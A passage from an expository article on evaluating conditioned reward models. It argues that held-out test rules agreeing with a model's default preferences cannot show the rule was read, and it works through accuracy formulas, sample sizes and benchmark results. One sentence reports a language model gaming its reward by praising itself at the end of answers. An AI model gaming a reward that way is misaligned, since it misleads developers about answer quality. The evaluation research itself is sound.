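# Norm-coincident test configurations in evaluations of conditioned reward models

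## Conditioned reward models and how their rule-following is tested

A reward model scores another language model's responses or picks the better of two. It is now usually a language model itself. Developers train the other model toward responses that score well, or use the scores to choose among several outputs. A language model prompted to act as a judge does the same job and also counts as a reward model.

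A conditioned reward model takes an additional text input at scoring time that specifies what to reward. The text may be a single rule, a long rubric, a company's safety policy or a description of the user. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, use the word "configuration" for safety policies that work this way, and the word also fits the other forms. Developers like configurations because adding a new rule requires only writing it. But someone must check that the scores depend on the text, usually by testing the model on rules that did not occur in training. If such a rule favors responses the model would have preferred anyway, a good result is weak evidence that the rule affected the scores.

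### How comparisons train a reward model

The raw material is a large set of comparisons. An annotator (a person, or another AI system) sees a prompt and two responses and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model assigns each response a number, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two numbers into a probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

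Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, $-\log P$, across the whole set. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. With the scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

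*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that most preference datasets record which response won but not why. A model that has to guess the reason may learn something that merely correlates with it, such as length. Often the question also lacks context needed to judge the answers. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether a doctor is asking, which the annotator doesn't know. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates as low as about 65% between human annotators on two-way choices and attributes part of the disagreement to missing context of this kind.

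An ordinary reward model keeps whatever mixture of reasons it learns. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) describe such a model as static because its preferences are stored in its parameters and changing them takes more training.

### Criteria as text

Jiang and colleagues write that when an organisation changes its content policy, developers using an ordinary reward model must collect new human annotations, retrain the reward model on them and rerun the reinforcement learning that shapes the language model. Yu and colleagues give a case that no single fixed reward model could handle. A customer service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail, so the same two responses to the same prompt should be ranked in opposite orders.

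A conditioned reward model replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y,c)$, where $c$ is the configuration. For a concrete case, take the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and two invented responses:

- Response A: "Blot the stain, cover it with salt for ten minutes, then rinse with cold water."
- Response B: "People spill wine all the time, and fabrics differ. There are products for this that you could look into."

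The configuration might be a principle from Yu and colleagues' collection, such as "Favor responses using clear, concise language without any jargons". Their model takes the principle, the prompt and the responses, and writes some reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. A plausible output would score response A 5 and response B 2, and rank A first.

Configurations take many forms. Pitis and colleagues supply the same kind of information as a one-line criterion ("Incorporates verified nutritional facts...") or as a short story about a student writing an essay for a nutrition class, and they also try user profiles that stay fixed across many prompts. A configuration can also be a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a chatbot. *SyRuP* (2026) trains its scorer on pairs in which one response satisfies the system prompt better than the other. Jiang and colleagues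 use a list of safety categories, each with a guideline on what it allows, and their model returns a safe/unsafe label and a reward between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues use a handful of example comparisons with no stated rule, so the model has to infer what the person who made the comparisons wanted.

Rubrics need a little arithmetic. In the form that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives, a rubric is a list of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with weights $w_k$, and the reward is

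$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the score of the response on one criterion. Some reward models write their own rubric before they judge, a practice that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) groups with criteria from people or from other models. For testing, the difference is considerable. When the criteria come from outside, there is an instruction that the model can fail to follow.

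### From SALMON to published constitutions

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced what they called an instructable reward model. They had a language model choose between two of its own responses under one principle at a time, and measured the strength of its preference by the probabilities it gave the two options, averaged over both orders of presentation. They also wrote a negative version of every principle. Under the negative version of "be concise", the model should favour a response that avoids addressing the task. Each training example combined several principles, some of them negated at random, and the label followed the principle that produced the strongest preference between the two responses.

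The benefit came later, during reinforcement learning, when Sun and colleagues used a somewhat different set of principles. When the language model found ways to raise its reward without improving its answers, such as praising itself at the end, they added a sentence forbidding the trick and kept the same reward model. They report that this worked well, but most of their evidence concerns the final assistant. As Yu and colleagues objected two years later, nobody had systematically measured how well the reward model itself applied unfamiliar principles.

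*RewardAnything*, discussed in the next subsection, was built around that measurement. Other papers of the period made similar claims for systems that take other forms of configuration. *R3*, for example, presents a "rubric-agnostic" reward model meant to work with any rubric the user supplies.

By 2026 the configuration could be a whole published document. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) derives 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, a long statement of how the model ought to behave. The experiments used 89 of these items. Language-model judges score a response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. A developer can change what the reward favours by changing a weight. For example, raising the weight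 on fulfilling requests produced models that were more helpful but also more harmful.

This design splits rule-following into two parts. The first is applying the weights, which is arithmetic and needs no testing. The second is the judge's scoring, which does need testing because the judge may score "excessively harsh feedback" by the definition it is given or by a general sense of which response is worse. The same question arises for a one-line principle.

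### A held-out test, step by step

The standard way to test rule-following, as in the rest of machine learning, is to use configurations that did not appear in the reward model's training data. These are called held-out configurations.

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a response. They trained on 150 and set the other 50 aside for testing. They also drew the training prompts and test prompts from different sources.

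For each pairing of a test principle with a prompt, ten language models each wrote a response under instructions to follow the principle. Some responses followed it better than others, and the reward model has to detect these differences.

To label the responses, four strong language models scored each one from 1 to 5 for adherence to the principle and ranked the whole set. An algorithm then searched for the longest ranking whose pairwise orderings enough of the models supported (for example, three out of four). Two people checked each result, and only the rankings that both accepted stayed in the benchmark, which is named RABench. It contains 1,002 rankings, which break down into 31,806 pairs.

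The last step is counting. For each pair, the reward model under test sees the principle, and its scores either put the two responses in the labelled order or they don't:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the labelled order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Yu and colleagues' model scored 81.9%, compared with 71.3% for the general-purpose model they started from and 50% for random guessing. They concluded that their model excels at adapting to new principles without retraining. Jiang and colleagues reason in the same way about safety policies. Their model reached an F1 score (which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms) of 94.6% on one benchmark of configurable safety and 75.8% on another, and they interpret these results as a substantial improvement in generalisation to configurations the model had not seen.

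When a conditioned reward model gives correct verdicts under a held-out rule, evaluators usually infer that it applied the rule. Holding the rule out excludes the possibility that the model had memorised how to score under that rule, but the model might still have given the same verdicts with no rule.

### Default preference and three kinds of test rule

A reward model's default preference is the verdict it gives with no configuration. Every reward model has one, including those designed for conditioning, because its training and that of the underlying language model lead it to favor some kinds of responses over others. In the wine stain example, almost any reward model should pick Response A by default, since it answers the question.

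Now supply three different rules for the same pair.

| Rule supplied | Verdict it requires | Default preference | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the response with clear steps the user can carry out. | A | A | norm-coincident |
| Prefer the response that leaves the user with nothing usable to do. | B | A | norm-conflicting |
| Prefer the response whose first letter comes later in the alphabet. | B | A | arbitrary |

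A configuration is norm-coincident when its correct verdicts mostly match the default preference, and norm-conflicting when they mostly oppose it. An arbitrary rule concerns a feature that common norms neither favour nor disfavour. The word "mostly" is needed because a single pair cannot show which kind a rule is. In the table, for example, B is correct under both the second and third rules. Over a few hundred pairs, the second rule would keep opposing the default, while the alphabet rule would agree with it about half the time, as long as first letters are unrelated to quality.

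Whether a configuration is norm-coincident or norm-conflicting also depends on the model. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo label the same test pairs from each user's perspective, and then ran their own reward model on the pairs with no profile supplied. It agreed with 78% of the labels for the second profile, 31% for the third, and 53% for the fifth. For that reward model, the second user was a largely norm-coincident configuration and the third a norm-conflicting one, although neither was designed to be so.

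A departure from the default does not prove that the model used the content of its configuration. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised dialogue, an evaluator with no knowledge of the user preferred the unpersonalised response in 62.5% of comparisons. With the user's true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, which *UXBench Pro* interprets as a sign that the shift depends on the match between user and profile. That seems right for most of the shift, but about three percentage points of it remained with the wrong profile.

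"Norm-coincident" is a descriptive label, not an established term, and papers describe the problem in other words. Pitis and colleagues come closest when they complain that, in the only earlier dataset of its kind, the preference under a stated context is "highly correlated with unconditioned preference", which is the same property seen across a whole dataset. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that list criteria without saying which takes priority when they conflict. A judge can agree with a human about the better response even though the rubric didn't settle the matter, and the paper notes that evaluations rarely test whether verdicts follow from the rubric. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe "post-hoc rationalization" in models that write their own criteria, where the model picks a winner from a superficial cue and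 then fills in judgments to match. After finding that a small judge model mostly kept its verdict when they reversed the criterion, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, question whether verdicts come from reasoning over the rubric at all.

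## Why a rule that agrees with common norms cannot show that it was read

Suppose a conditioned reward model scores 96% on a held-out rule that requires clear answers. The strength of this evidence that the model applied the rule depends on what the model would score if it always applied the rule and what it would score if it never did.

### The accuracy formula

The formula needs three quantities.

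- $q$ is the default agreement rate, the share of test pairs on which the default preference equals the verdict the rule requires. A model that ignores the rule scores exactly $q$.
- $a$ is the model's accuracy when it follows the rule. It usually falls short of 1, because models misjudge responses and because some test labels are wrong.
- $r$ is the reading rate, the share of verdicts that follow the rule and not the default.

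Take $N$ test pairs. On $rN$ of them the model follows the rule, and it gets $a \cdot rN$ of those right. On the other $(1-r)N$ it gives its default verdict, which is right $q \cdot (1-r)N$ times. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives the accuracy:

$$A = r\,a + (1-r)\,q$$

This assumes that the pairs on which the model reads the rule are much like the rest. A real model might apply the rule mainly when the two responses are close in quality, in which case the formula is only approximate. It is good enough to show what a test can detect, and the point is easier to see after rearranging:

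$$A = q + r\,(a - q)$$

The evaluator observes $A$ and wants to know $r$. The reading rate enters only through the second term, and $a-q$ is the most that term can contribute. When $q$ equals $a$ the term is zero, and the model scores the same whether it reads every rule or none. With $a$ fixed at 0.97, the scores come out like this:

| Default agreement $q$ | Score if the model never reads the rule | Score if it reads half the time | Score if it always reads |
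|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 73.5% | 97% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 88.5% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 96% | 97% |

In the bottom row, the 96% from the opening example corresponds to a model that reads the rule half the time. The same figure also fits a model that always reads it and has $a = 0.96$, or one that never reads it and has $q = 0.96$. To tell these models apart, an evaluator would have to know $a$ to within a fraction of a percentage point, and no evaluator knows it that precisely.

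Also, $a$ can be lower than $q$. If a rule takes some interpretation, and a model that always reads it applies it correctly only 90% of the time, that model scores 90%, while a model that ignores the rule scores 95%. Anyone choosing between the two by score on this test would pick the one that ignores the rule.

### How many pairs it takes

One way to look for reading is to run the model on one sample of pairs with the rule and on another sample without it, and compare the two accuracies. Statisticians call each sample an arm. For a model that always reads, the usual approximation for the number of pairs needed in each arm is

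$$n \approx (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \; \frac{a(1-a) + q(1-q)}{(a-q)^2}$$

The first factor depends on the error rates the evaluator accepts. It is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, or about 7.85, for a two-sided test with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Take $a = 0.97$ again, which is a realistic figure: it is the rate at which human checkers agreed with the labels in one of the datasets that Pitis and colleagues built. With $q = 0.95$,

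$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.0291 + 0.0475}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

With $q = 0.5$,

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.0291 + 0.25}{0.47^2} \approx 10$$

(The approximation is rough for samples that small. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on it, needs about 15.)

The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the arms, so small differences require large samples. With 200 pairs per arm and $q = 0.95$, an evaluator has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a model that reads the rule every time. If the model reads the rule half the time, the difference shrinks to one percentage point and the requirement rises to about 6,700 pairs per arm. Using the same pairs in both arms can help, because only the verdicts that change matter. But even in the best case, where the rule corrects some errors and never introduces a new one, the evaluator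 needs around 400 pairs.

A larger benchmark would reduce sampling error, but that alone would not show that the model had read the rule. In *UXBench Pro*, even the wrong user profile produced a shift of more than two points. More pairs would measure such a shift more precisely without revealing its cause.

### The same point as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Let one hypothesis be that the model always reads the rule and the other that it never does. If the model gets $k$ of $n$ pairs right, the ratio is

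$$\text{LR} = \left(\frac{a}{q}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-a}{1-q}\right)^{n-k}$$

Each correct verdict multiplies the odds in favour of reading by $a/q$. With $a = 0.97$ and $q = 0.95$ that factor is 1.02, so ten correct verdicts in a row multiply the odds by 1.23. With $q = 0.5$ the factor is 1.94, and ten in a row multiply them by about 755.

A score of 97 out of 100 on the first test, which is what a perfect reader should score, gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6. That would raise a 50% probability that the model read the rule to 62%.

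When $a$ and $q$ are equal, each verdict has a ratio of exactly 1, so adding more pairs does not help. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* contains a clean case in its benchmark, TradeoffBench, which gave judge models the exact outcome of a comparison on five pass/fail criteria, with no response text to interpret. The judge could name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to declare the pair undetermined, and the instructions expressly banned majority voting.

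On 2,566 of the pairs, one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on some. A judge that counts criteria instead of following the rule picks the same winner on these pairs as a judge that follows it. The two also agree on another 289 pairs, whose results were identical. Six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, scored 100% on all of these. On the remaining 1,345 pairs, where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases. Some of those choices depended on which response came first, but in all 577 cases where a judge chose the same response in both orders, it chose the one ahead on more criteria.

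Six judges had perfect scores on 2,855 easy pairs, where the rule agreed with common norms, but on conflicting criteria the worst of them broke the rule about nine times as often as the best. This weakness may not last, since three configurations with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments on conflicting criteria. Scores on the easy pairs would not have shown that improvement either.

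### Preference Bench with and without its criteria

The clearest measurement on ordinary text concerns Preference Bench, which has 200 criteria and about 2,000 pairs of responses. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built it in *Prometheus 2* to test an open model that judges each pair by a criterion supplied with it.

The pairs come from a procedure the same group published a year earlier. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 expand 50 handwritten rubrics into a thousand and write instructions to suit each one. For every instruction, GPT-4 then wrote five responses, one meant to earn each score from 1 to 5. Preference Bench pairs two of these responses and treats the one written for the higher score as the correct answer.

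This probably explains why default preferences do so well on it. The procedure doesn't require a low-scoring response to be good in any other way, so a response written to earn a 2 for cultural sensitivity is likely to be worse overall. A model can detect that without being given cultural sensitivity as the criterion.

Pitis and colleagues ran nine models on Preference Bench with the criterion and without it. They did the same on their own pairs, built so that each response wins under one of two criteria and neither wins without one. The results for six of the models:

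| Model | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion | Ambiguous pairs, no criterion | Ambiguous pairs, with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.503 | 0.799 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.523 | 0.876 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.518 | 0.679 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.516 | 0.925 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.502 | 0.901 |
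| Mistral CARM (7B), trained by Pitis and colleagues | 0.913 | 0.919 | 0.511 | 0.985 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the absolute numbers don't show how well current judges follow criteria. The important result is the contrast between the two halves of the table.

Adding the criteria raised Prometheus-2's accuracy on Preference Bench by only 0.001, or about two pairs out of 1,998. On the ambiguous pairs, the criterion raised accuracy by 30 points. The model's default preference could not have produced that gain, since it was right only half the time. The model was therefore reading the criteria, but Preference Bench could not distinguish it from a model that ignored them.

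Prometheus-2's 0.950 may be unusually high because Kim and colleagues trained it on 200,000 comparisons produced in the same way as Preference Bench. The model had plenty of opportunity to learn what GPT-4's better and worse responses look like, with or without a criterion. But the other eight models show the same pattern without having trained on that data. They scored between 0.80 and 0.92 with no criterion, and adding the criterion changed their accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.2 points. On the ambiguous pairs, it added between 16 and 47 points.

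The Mistral CARM row is the most useful because it distinguishes a small $a-q$ from a small $r$. The model scores 0.985 on the ambiguous pairs, so it follows criteria nearly all the time, at least on pairs like those it was trained on. Yet it gained only 0.6 of a point on Preference Bench, probably because $a$ is about 0.92 there and $q$ is 0.913, so reading the criteria could add almost nothing.

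A developer who relied on Preference Bench could choose the wrong model. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned one base reward model on different data. The version trained on the Prometheus 2 comparisons scored 0.976 on Preference Bench, against 0.919 for Mistral CARM. On the ambiguous pairs, Mistral CARM scored higher, at 0.985 against 0.908.

Each version won on the data closest to its own training, so neither comparison is strong evidence of which is better. A third benchmark, Multifaceted Bench, is fairer because neither version trained on it and its pairs also need a context (a system prompt) to decide. Mistral CARM scored 0.787 there, the other version 0.641, and the base model 0.679. The training that added six points to the other version's score on Preference Bench therefore showed no benefit for system prompts.

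The same thing happened on a smaller scale with a 2-billion-parameter model. Training on reversing pairs raised its accuracy on ambiguous pairs from 0.761 to 0.968, but its Preference Bench score fell from 0.861 to 0.849, so anyone relying only on Preference Bench would have rejected the new version.

### New wording, familiar verdicts

The same is true of a rule held out of training. A model that ignores its rules can still give the required verdicts without having memorised them, because training on other preference data gives it a default preference that produces those verdicts.

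In the formula, $q$ depends on the verdicts the rule requires and on the model's defaults. Deleting one sentence from the training set doesn't change those verdicts and barely changes the defaults. If anything, holding out the rule makes the test weaker, because a model may apply an unfamiliar rule less accurately, which lowers $a$ and brings it closer to $q$.

Researchers usually make held-out rules by writing one collection and setting part of it aside, which adds to the problem because any agreement with common norms in the collection carries over to the test rules. The 2023 test set of Kim and colleagues has an "unseen rubric" part with 50 new rubrics, which they generated in the same way as the training rubrics. The collection that Yu and colleagues split into training and test principles includes "Value responses with a clear, well-organized information flow" and "Good responses should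 demonstrate coherent thought processes". A reward model that was never given either principle would still tend to prefer organised, coherent answers.

But one principle in the collection asks for detail with illustrative examples and another for concise language, and a default preference about length can't satisfy both. So $q$ on RABench, their benchmark, is presumably well below 1 for some principles. How far below affects how much of the headline 81.9% comes from the principles. Random guessing would score 50%, but a model that ignores principles doesn't guess at random. If the same model scored 75%, say, with the principles removed, they would account for about 7 points of the result, not 32.

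The 10.6-point improvement over the starting model is similarly ambiguous. Training on many careful comparisons could raise $A$ by raising the reading rate, by making the model better at applying rules it already read, or by giving it better defaults.

### Two ways to misread a comparison with the default

The formula treats every verdict as following either the rule or the default. Some verdicts follow neither, and then a large gain from the configuration can mislead.

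*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models whose configuration is a set of earlier comparisons by the same user. On one dataset, supplying these comparisons raised a model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%. Under the formula, those figures would suggest that the model reads its configuration nearly all the time. Wang and colleagues then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the earlier comparisons and left the text unchanged. The verdicts should have reversed, because the altered history described a user with the opposite tastes, but on average only 14% of the initially correct verdicts did.

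The models were using the history, then, but mostly not the preferences recorded in it. Wang and colleagues suspect they relied on shortcuts, such as the user's earlier questions. The accuracy figures come from training data, which a model can also memorise, so the gain may be smaller for new users. A low $q$ rules out the default preference as the explanation for a high score, but explanations other than reading may remain.

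The opposite mistake is to see no gain and conclude that the model ignored its configuration. *C2* (2026) tested two judge models with rubrics sampled from a language model. A random rubric changed one judge's agreement with a fixed set of preference labels from 50.3% to 48.3%, and the other's from 61.0% to 62.4%. These small changes make it look as if the rubrics had no effect.

But when the experiment used only rubrics that GPT-5 had graded as good, the two judges' accuracy rose to 58.5% and 74.7%. With rubrics graded as poor, it fell to 39.6% and 49.3% on the same 300 examples. Both judges had been responding to their rubrics, but the effects of good and poor rubrics had cancelled out in the average. As with Prometheus-2, a judge can score the same with and without a rule even when the rule strongly affects its judgments.

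### What a norm-coincident test is good for

A low score on a norm-coincident rule can be better evidence than a high score that the rule's text had an effect. Suppose $q$ is 0.95 and the model scores 80% once the rule is added. By the formula, $A$ always lies between $a$ and $q$, so $a$ can be at most 0.80. The model must therefore have responded to the rule on some pairs, and responded badly.

Prometheus-2 shows a mild version of this effect. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.5% when Pitis and colleagues added contexts to Reward Bench, a general test of reward models. Many of these contexts specified only that the answer should be relevant, helpful and harmless. The drop is small, but a developer would want to know about it before adding similar text to every prompt.

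A judge can also fail so badly that a test can expose it without using a rule that opposes its defaults. Bagaria and colleagues took rubrics that clinicians had written for medical conversations and had a language model write two responses for each, one meant to satisfy the rubric and one meant to violate it. A judge with decent medical defaults should pass many of these tests without reading the rubric. Yet the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, changed its verdict as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Bagaria and colleagues note that ambiguous rubrics and badly constructed responses may explain part of this, but a result that low is still a good enough reason not to rely on that judge for those rubrics.

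Norm-coincident tests also measure how well a model scores answers under ordinary rules, and most rules that people write are ordinary. In 2023 Kim and colleagues compared their model's scores with human scores under 45 custom rubrics and found a correlation of 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Preference Bench also separates strong judges from weak ones. Llama 2 Chat 7B, an early open model, got 58.6% on it. A team that will only ever ask for clear and helpful answers can use these numbers as they stand, because it has little reason to care whether a correct verdict came from the rule or from the default.

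When a team writes a rule because it wants something the default doesn't provide, the pairs that matter are those on which the rule and the default disagree. A model that ignores the rule gets all of these pairs wrong. For Prometheus-2, Preference Bench contains about 100 of them. Scoring only those pairs would be unreliable if the benchmark contains labelling errors. A sound default disagrees with a wrong label, so mislabelled pairs would be concentrated among the 100. If 3% of the benchmark's labels were wrong, as many as 60 of the 100 could be errors.

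## Checking a planned test rule against the model's defaults

An evaluator can measure $q$ for a planned rule by running the reward model once on the test pairs without the rule and counting how often its verdict matches the one the rule requires. Two more runs, one with an unrelated rule and one with the intended rule, show whether a change in score comes from the rule's content. It also helps to check whether the rule determines which response in a pair should win.

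### Three runs on the same pairs

The first run supplies no configuration, which can be difficult because many conditioned reward models use a fixed prompt with a slot for the rule. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025; not the Wang and colleagues who swapped labels in user histories) extracted 1,414 distinct principles from written human feedback, most of them a single word such as "clarity". They trained a model to answer Yes or No when asked whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward is the log-probability of Yes minus that of No. Leaving the slot empty produces a question that makes no sense and that the model never saw in training.

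An evaluator can measure the model's default by rewriting the prompt to ask only whether the response is good, or by filling the rule slot with a rule that adds nothing, such as "Good responses are preferred", which Yu and colleagues used as their example of a vague principle. Trying both is safer. If $q$ differs by five points between them, the evaluator doesn't know the default to better than five points.

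If a judge compares two responses, the evaluator should also run every pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues tested Yu and colleagues' model on JudgeBench, a benchmark that mostly tests judgments of correctness. The model chose the better response in 77.1% of pairs when that response came first, in 65.1% when it came second, and in 62.6% in both orders. These figures imply that the verdict changed with the order in about 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the model has no stable default. Averaging the two orders gives an accuracy of 71.1%, while requiring both to be right gives 62.6%, so the evaluator has to use the same scoring method in every run.

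An evaluator who judges each pair only once may also mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the rule. In *PReMISE*, a framework for auditing the rubrics that judges use, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) found that about 60% of the pairs a judge had got wrong on a single attempt came out right under repeated sampling with the same rubric. They therefore took a majority vote over five samples for each verdict.

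The second run replaces the intended configuration with an unrelated one of about the same length and format. It catches changes that any rule would produce, for example by making the model more careful. A rule drawn at random from the same collection may be too similar to the intended one. If the intended rule favours clear answers and the substitute favours organised ones, a model that reads both perfectly will give nearly the same verdicts, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the content had no effect. A better substitute is a rule that doesn't favour either response, such as a requirement to answer in English when both are in English.

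The third run supplies the intended rule. The results below are invented and cover four rules, with 200 pairs each. Each percentage is the share of pairs on which the model's verdict matches the one the intended rule requires.

| Intended rule | No rule ($q$) | Unrelated rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the clearer answer | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Prefer the answer with fewer words | 36% | 39% | 90% |
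| Prefer the answer whose second sentence is shorter | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Prefer the answer that names a source | 64% | 75% | 76% |

The model clearly responds to the rule about word count. It shows no sign of applying the rule about the second sentence, and the evaluator can't conclude much either way about the clarity rule. In the last row, an unrelated rule produced eleven of the twelve points gained with the rule about sources. Without the second run, the twelve-point gain would have looked like evidence that the model had read the rule about sources.

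Wang and colleagues' results may include a case like the last row. For most categories of JudgeBench they supplied an obviously suitable principle, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics, but for reasoning they list "ethical compliance". The model scored 74.5% on reasoning with that principle. With "accuracy of information", which seems far more relevant, it scored 69.4%, the same as an ordinary reward model that takes no principle. The published percentages fit a set of 98 pairs, so the difference is only five verdicts and could be chance. Even if it isn't, it shouldn't be credited to the model's understanding of ethics.

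The same experiment covered whole benchmarks. On RM-Bench, which also mostly tests correctness, Wang and colleagues' model scored 83.6% with principles chosen by category and 81.9% with "accuracy of information" as the principle throughout. The ordinary model scored 78.5%, so the conditioned model kept about two thirds of its lead when the principle never changed. The same change cut its lead on JudgeBench from 7.4 points to 2.0. Accuracy is relevant to both benchmarks, so this is a weaker control than the one described above. It still shows that a conditioned model can beat an ordinary one without the choice of principle mattering much.

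### Sorting the rules

With $q$ in hand, a simple convention is to call a rule neutral when $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, norm-coincident above that range and norm-conflicting below it. The boundaries are arbitrary, and small samples blur them. The 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

which for $q = 0.6$ and 200 pairs is about 7 points. A rule with a measured $q$ of 0.62 could belong in either group.

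The average can also be neutral when the model has opposite tendencies on different kinds of prompt. Suppose a model prefers long answers to coding questions and short answers to requests for dangerous information. A rule that favours short answers would be norm-conflicting on the coding questions and norm-coincident on the dangerous requests, and the average might be 0.5. The evaluator should compute $q$ separately for each kind of prompt, at least where there are enough pairs.

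### Whose default to measure

The $q$ in the accuracy formula belongs to the model under test, so its score should be interpreted using that model's default. A benchmark has many users with different models, and its builder can't measure all of them. The builder also shouldn't keep only the pairs that one model gets wrong by default. This would concentrate labelling errors and select pairs that the model got wrong by chance, making the test unfair to that model and easier for other models.

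A developer can use the base model to plan a test before training the conditioned model from it. Comparing the two models' defaults after training shows whether training changed the defaults or the use of the rule. But the base model's $q$ can't replace the trained model's, because training on preferences is meant to change defaults.

Other reward models are probably the best choice for a published benchmark, because the figure for each rule then stays the same whatever model someone tests later. Using several is better than using one, since their defaults differ, and the highest $q$ among them is a sensible warning level. If one ordinary reward model can score 90% without the rule, a new model might too.

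People's judgments are the most direct evidence about common norms, and they don't go out of date with each new model. But they cost more, and people disagree. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* shows how much they disagree in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. The paper predicted that a person would prefer a response overall if it was at least as good as the other on all three criteria and better on at least one. The prediction was wrong in 16 of 2,707 cases when it used the person's own scores on the criteria, and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the average scores of the other three people. A rule can therefore match the average person's preference and still oppose that of the person whose labels the test uses.

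### PrincipleBench

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to measure whether reward models follow stated principles. It has 487 response pairs covering seven principles. Human annotators had marked whether each response had certain faults, including "contains incorrect information", "contains repetitions" and "key information is missing". Wang and colleagues reworded the faults as positive principles, such as "accuracy of facts" and "avoidance of repetition". They kept a pair only if all three annotators agreed and only one response satisfied the principle.

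All seven principles look norm-coincident, since each rules out something that people dislike in almost any answer. That alone doesn't determine $q$, because the filter didn't require the two responses to be equal in other ways, or the one that satisfies the principle to be better overall. For example, the clearer response could still be wrong.

Measurements are available in this case because Wang and colleagues also tested three reward models that take no principle. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of pairs for each principle, and the seven counts total 487.

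| Principle | Pairs | Ordinary model, similar training data | Llama-3.3-Nemotron reward model | Wang and colleagues' conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to prompt requirements | 150 | 90.7% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy of facts | 94 | 91.5% | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| Completeness of essential information | 89 | 88.8% | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| Alignment with prompt | 59 | 89.8% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
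| Avoidance of repetition | 39 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Clarity of expression | 32 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| Language compliance | 24 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| All | 487 | 89.5% | 89.7% | 91.6% |

These scores are the default agreement rates of the two models that take no principle, and they are close to 90% overall. A third such model scored 87.5%. The conditioned model gets ten more pairs right than the ordinary model trained on similar data. If those two models disagree on fifty pairs, a split of 30 to 20 or more uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

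Wang and colleagues don't report a run of the conditioned model without a principle, so its $q$ is unknown. It could be 0.9, like the others, or much lower if training made the model dependent on the principle. The table does show that a model can score about 90% on PrincipleBench without reading the principle.

One result on PrincipleBench runs counter to the benchmark's purpose. A second conditioned model from the same group, which reasons before answering, scored 83.8%, below all three models that take no principle. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason focus too much on logical correctness and too little on qualities like repetition. That may be right, and a high $q$ also puts a model that reads the principle but applies it imperfectly at a disadvantage. Yet this model judged all 24 pairs about language compliance correctly, while two of the models without a principle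 got only 16. These pairs may be a useful test of whether a model reads the principle, but 24 are too few to rely on.

### RABench

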